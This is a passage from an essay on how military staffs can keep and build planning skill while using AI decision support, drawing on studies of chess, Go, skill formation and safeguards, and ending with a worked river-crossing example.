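*AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*, from the University at Albany, reports that players of the board game Go also improved after strong AI programs became available, with younger players gaining more than older ones. Outside games, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while AI assessed and coached them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. In all these cases the person still does the task, and the AI supplies an opponent or criticism.

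However, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Much Can AI Improve Human Performance?* explains that chess players who trained against machines became worse at noticing and exploiting human mistakes, because the machines seldom blundered as tired people do. *Training with AI Competing Against Humans* (2023), a working paper from the same project, reports that these players also entered fewer tournaments. An army could likewise replace field exercises with simulated ones to save money, and its officers would then see fewer real units get lost, run late or misunderstand an order.

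### Does a simulated battle teach the right lessons?

A chess computer plays by the same rules as a human opponent, and both players can see who won. In a simulated battle, by contrast, the designer has to decide what an enemy company does after losing half its vehicles, and may be wrong. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, point out that simulations of missiles, tanks and ships are easier to trust than simulations of human decisions, because engineers can test the equipment. They cite research showing that, apart from physics-based models, few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated.

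An officer can therefore learn from a simulation how long a column takes to pass through a village. He should be more wary of the lesson that an outflanked enemy withdraws, which may be true only of the program. One remedy is to vary the opponent, so that the enemy withdraws in one battle, counterattacks in the next and behaves irrationally in a third. The officer then learns to look for signs of what this enemy is doing, although the designers still choose which behaviours he meets.

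People can make an exercise misleading too. In the US exercise Millennium Challenge 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank much of the US fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what he could do. They could have changed an AI opponent's settings just as easily, without the complaints that Van Riper made.

Officers in several countries already train with AI. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes how allied forces used AI decision support in the exercise Talisman Sabre 2025. It cautions that such exercises may overstate readiness if they lack the stress and unpredictability of a real enemy. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, argues that training for higher command is not yet systematically designed to teach officers to use AI. He recommends simulation-based planning exercises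 followed by compulsory reflection.

The staff-college trials in the United States examined how students plan with AI, but a college also needs to know how well they can plan later without it. A college could let half a class use AI for a term while the other half plans by hand, then give everyone the same problem with no software. Among the students who used AI, those who asked it for finished plans might do worse than those who used it to find flaws in their own plans.

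Besides its AI training opponents, the PLA has a dedicated opposing force at its Zhurihe base in Inner Mongolia. That force has often beaten visiting brigades since the mid-2010s, so not every Chinese exercise is a scripted victory. A simulator can also be useful because a commander can lose to it in private. But if the officers who decide on his promotion see the results, he still has a reason to choose an easy enemy.

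### Qualifying operators and certifying units

Probasco and colleagues propose five safeguards: limits on when and where a system may be used, qualified operators, recurring certification of units, responsible-AI officers, and incident records. All five apply to organisations and people rather than to the software. They report no trial that measured the effect of any of these safeguards on a military staff, so the case for each depends on evidence from elsewhere.

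The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, already runs a programme to train and qualify people who use AI. Such training takes up instructors' time and keeps trainees away from their units for weeks, and operators would need retraining whenever an update changed how the system behaves.

General teaching about AI may not be enough to keep officers from accepting bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors even though they had been trained in AI literacy. A qualifying examination should therefore include wrong plans, and an officer who accepts too many of them should fail. Even then, a pass would show that he can use the system safely on familiar problems, but not that he could command without it.

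Recurring certification takes the whole unit away from other training and requires outside examiners, preferably from a headquarters that gains nothing from a good result. Probasco and colleagues also want units to keep records of how they use a system and share its performance figures with analysts. Examiners could use those records to see whether the staff ever changes a plan before approving it.

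Part of every certification should take place without AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve logic puzzles alone, then gave most of them optional AI help, then had everyone work alone again. Those who had used AI did worse in the last phase than their assisted results predicted, while those who had not used it did better than predicted. A commander who judged his staff only by the plans it made with AI would probably overrate its ability to plan without it.

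Yao's own study of competitive programmers supports such tests less directly. Yao followed 10,419 users of a practice website and inferred AI use from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Users who showed stronger signs improved about 6 percent less, but this link was not significant among those who had qualified for contests that ban AI. Perhaps people who expect to work without AI use it to practise rather than to solve problems for them. But talented people may also be more likely to qualify, and Yao could not observe AI use directly.

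### Responsible-AI officers and incident records

A responsible-AI officer would handle problems with software much as a unit's safety officer handles accidents. He would answer colleagues' questions, pass on warnings from other units and report failures to a central collection. The main drawback is the time this would take, which is considerable for a battalion already short of officers. If the unit gives the job to its newest lieutenant as an extra duty, he may not dare to tell the operations officer to stop using a tool.

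Incident records could do more than any other safeguard to make up for a lack of experience, because a new staff can read about mistakes it has not yet made. A useful entry would describe the plan, the error, who caught it and what that person noticed. A hundred such entries about river crossings or supply routes would also give instructors material for exercises. Probasco and colleagues suggest publishing some reports so that other armies and civilians can learn from them, though enemies could too.

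The records depend on officers admitting mistakes. Air forces collect useful accident reports partly because a pilot can often report an error without ending his career. In the PLA after the purges, an officer might hide the failure of a system that his general had praised, and headquarters could take the lack of reports as proof that the system works. A promise to protect people who report failures is hard to make believable, especially in a command that punishes bad news.

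### Planning first and finding planted errors

A staff can also make its own plan before looking at the AI's. The officers write down what they think the enemy will do, sketch a course of action and estimate how long it will take. They then open the AI's plan and explain each important difference. Officers who already have a view are more likely to notice a strange assumption in the AI's plan, and the comparison gives them feedback on their own planning.

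The experiment by Wu and colleagues supports this indirectly. People who spent a larger share of their time reasoning alone improved more, and the number of times they asked for help made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for that share. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to think first, and the conditions they did assign had weak effects. The AI was also always right about the puzzles, so the experiment could not show whether thinking first helps people reject bad advice.

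Some evidence suggests that using AI can also help people build skill. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* discusses a study in which law students who used AI early on, to put together legal materials, did better later even without it. A novice who doesn't know where to begin may learn more from a good summary than from an hour of struggling with the documents. It may be best to let AI summarise the documents but have officers decide what follows from them before they see its plan.

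A crew facing a missile does not have time for this method, but a staff with a day to prepare can easily fit in a 20-minute sketch. The commander should ask to see the sketch, because tired officers will otherwise open the AI's plan first and write their supposedly independent view afterwards.

Exercises with planted errors test whether officers can find faults in a plan. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of bags. An instructor could change one assumption in an otherwise sound plan, such as the load a bridge can bear. The exercises also need to include plans with no errors, or an officer could get full marks by rejecting everything.

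A test with few planted errors gives only a rough measure of an officer's skill. An officer who finds 12 of 20 has caught 60 percent, but his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. Instructors would therefore need many examples, and experienced planners to write them. Officers may also learn to find the kinds of errors that instructors tend to plant while missing others. Instructors must remove every false plan after the exercise, because a unit could mistake one left in the system for a real plan.

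### Narrower uses and smaller staffs

Probasco and colleagues want commanders to be able to withdraw permission to use a system when conditions change. The US Navy already sets strict conditions for when crews may let its Close-in Weapons System, a gun that defends ships at short range, fire on its own.

A force could give inexperienced staffs narrower permission to use AI than experienced ones. The limits should depend on what a staff can check. A new staff could use software freely to count fuel or search images, but need a second headquarters to approve a plan that relies on a forecast of the enemy's behaviour. Withholding AI from novices entirely would lose its benefits where they are often largest. Pedersen and colleagues recommend colonoscopy AI mainly for trainees, because experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from it.

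This would slow the staff down, and officers may evade the rule by calling a forecast a summary. The brigade also has to answer quickly. If four battalions each refer six questions and each question takes 20 minutes, one brigade officer has eight hours of work. The limits should loosen as a staff passes tests, so that its officers have a reason to learn.

AI also lets a headquarters run with fewer people, which makes it harder for an enemy to find because it needs fewer vehicles and sends fewer radio signals. An essay in War on the Rocks proposes a trial headquarters that would cut mostly the people who produce information and keep those with the expertise to challenge it. The essay acknowledges that a small staff may lose the habit of planning without machines and be helpless when the network fails. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), who has worked at the Pentagon and the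 White House, supports automating much staff work but fears that too much automation would weaken critical thinking.

The proposal does more to protect current experts than future ones, because the people who produce information are often juniors who would later learn to challenge it. For example, a headquarters with 15 senior officers who stay for five years and 45 junior officers who stay for three would need to replace three seniors a year and could choose from the 15 juniors who finish each year. If it kept every senior post but cut the juniors to 15, only five would finish each year, and three of them would have to be good enough to promote.

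A force can help officers gain judgment by keeping some junior posts mainly for training. It then pays more salaries and runs a larger headquarters than its daily work requires, but it has spare people when someone is killed or a network goes down. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) recommends that academies have officers record the reasoning behind their decisions, challenge one another's plans and practise with methods that need no computer. The paper bases these recommendations on military theory and does not test them, but a force that expects jamming would need officers who can work without computers anyway.

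### A new staff and a river crossing

Suppose a newly formed battalion staff receives an AI plan at noon for crossing a river that night. None of its officers has planned a crossing. Two rafts, each carrying two vehicles and taking 12 minutes per round trip, are to move the battalion's 60 vehicles from 1 a.m. to 4 a.m., finishing an hour before it gets light. The plan assumes that the nearest enemy reserve needs two hours to reach the far bank.

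The staff spends 20 minutes on its own sketch before opening the plan, then divides up the checks.

| Part of the plan | Who checks it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles and rafts that work | Battalion | Count them |
| Width, current and state of the banks | Battalion, with engineers | Measure them and compare the plan's figures |
| Crossing time | Battalion | Recalculate it by hand |
| Extra rafts | Brigade | Compare the needs of other units |
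| Artillery, air defence and use of the roads | Brigade | Coordinate with neighbouring units |
| The enemy's reaction | Brigade, and division if necessary | Compare the forecast with separate intelligence |

The AI's arithmetic is right. The two rafts move four vehicles per round trip, so they need 15 round trips, or three hours. But the engineers find that recent rain has made the river wider and faster than the plan assumes, and they estimate 20 minutes per round trip. The crossing would then take five hours and end at 6 a.m. When it gets light at 5 a.m., 12 vehicles would still be waiting on the near bank.

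These are predictions about physical things, so even a new staff can check them with a tape measure and a pencil. The staff cannot judge whether the enemy will take two hours to arrive, but it can calculate how much depends on that. In two hours, the original plan would have put 40 vehicles on the far bank, while the slower rafts would have moved only 24. If the enemy arrived after one hour, the slower rafts would have moved only 12 vehicles across to face them.

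The battalion can now ask the brigade whether the two-hour estimate is reliable enough to risk having only 24 vehicles across. The brigade's intelligence officer may know that the enemy reserve moved closer yesterday, or that it has reacted slowly all week, but he cannot be certain of the estimate either. The brigade could lend a third raft, which would cut the crossing to three hours and 20 minutes and put 36 vehicles across after two hours. It could also choose another night or place.

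This works only if the brigade staff have more experience than the battalion's. In an army that has just replaced many of its commanders, the two staffs may be equally new and may rely on the same software, so a second approval would add very little. An academy instructor, or an engineer officer who has run crossings in exercises, could help more than a headquarters that outranks the battalion but has no more experience.

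If the battalion loses its connection to the AI, it can continue with a printed plan and its own calculations, as long as its officers have practised this. Losing contact with the brigade as well is more serious, so the brigade should decide in advance what the battalion does in that case. It might allow the crossing to start only if all three rafts work, the engineers' measurements are still accurate and a patrol on the far bank has seen no armoured vehicles. Otherwise, the battalion would wait and send a messenger.

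Waiting could also endanger a neighbouring battalion if it is relying on the crossing to protect its flank. The brigade has to say beforehand whether protecting that flank matters more than the risk of crossing without contact. If communications fail at 3 a.m., when 36 vehicles are across, stopping would leave them isolated. The order could be to keep the rafts running unless they come under fire, hold the ground near the bank and go no further until contact returns.

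An inexperienced commander can follow these instructions, but he'll have to use his own judgment for anything they don't cover. The next morning his staff can compare its own sketch, the AI's plan and the engineers' estimate with the time the crossing actually took. An instructor can then change the river, the number of rafts or the enemy's reaction and have the staff plan the crossing again without the software.
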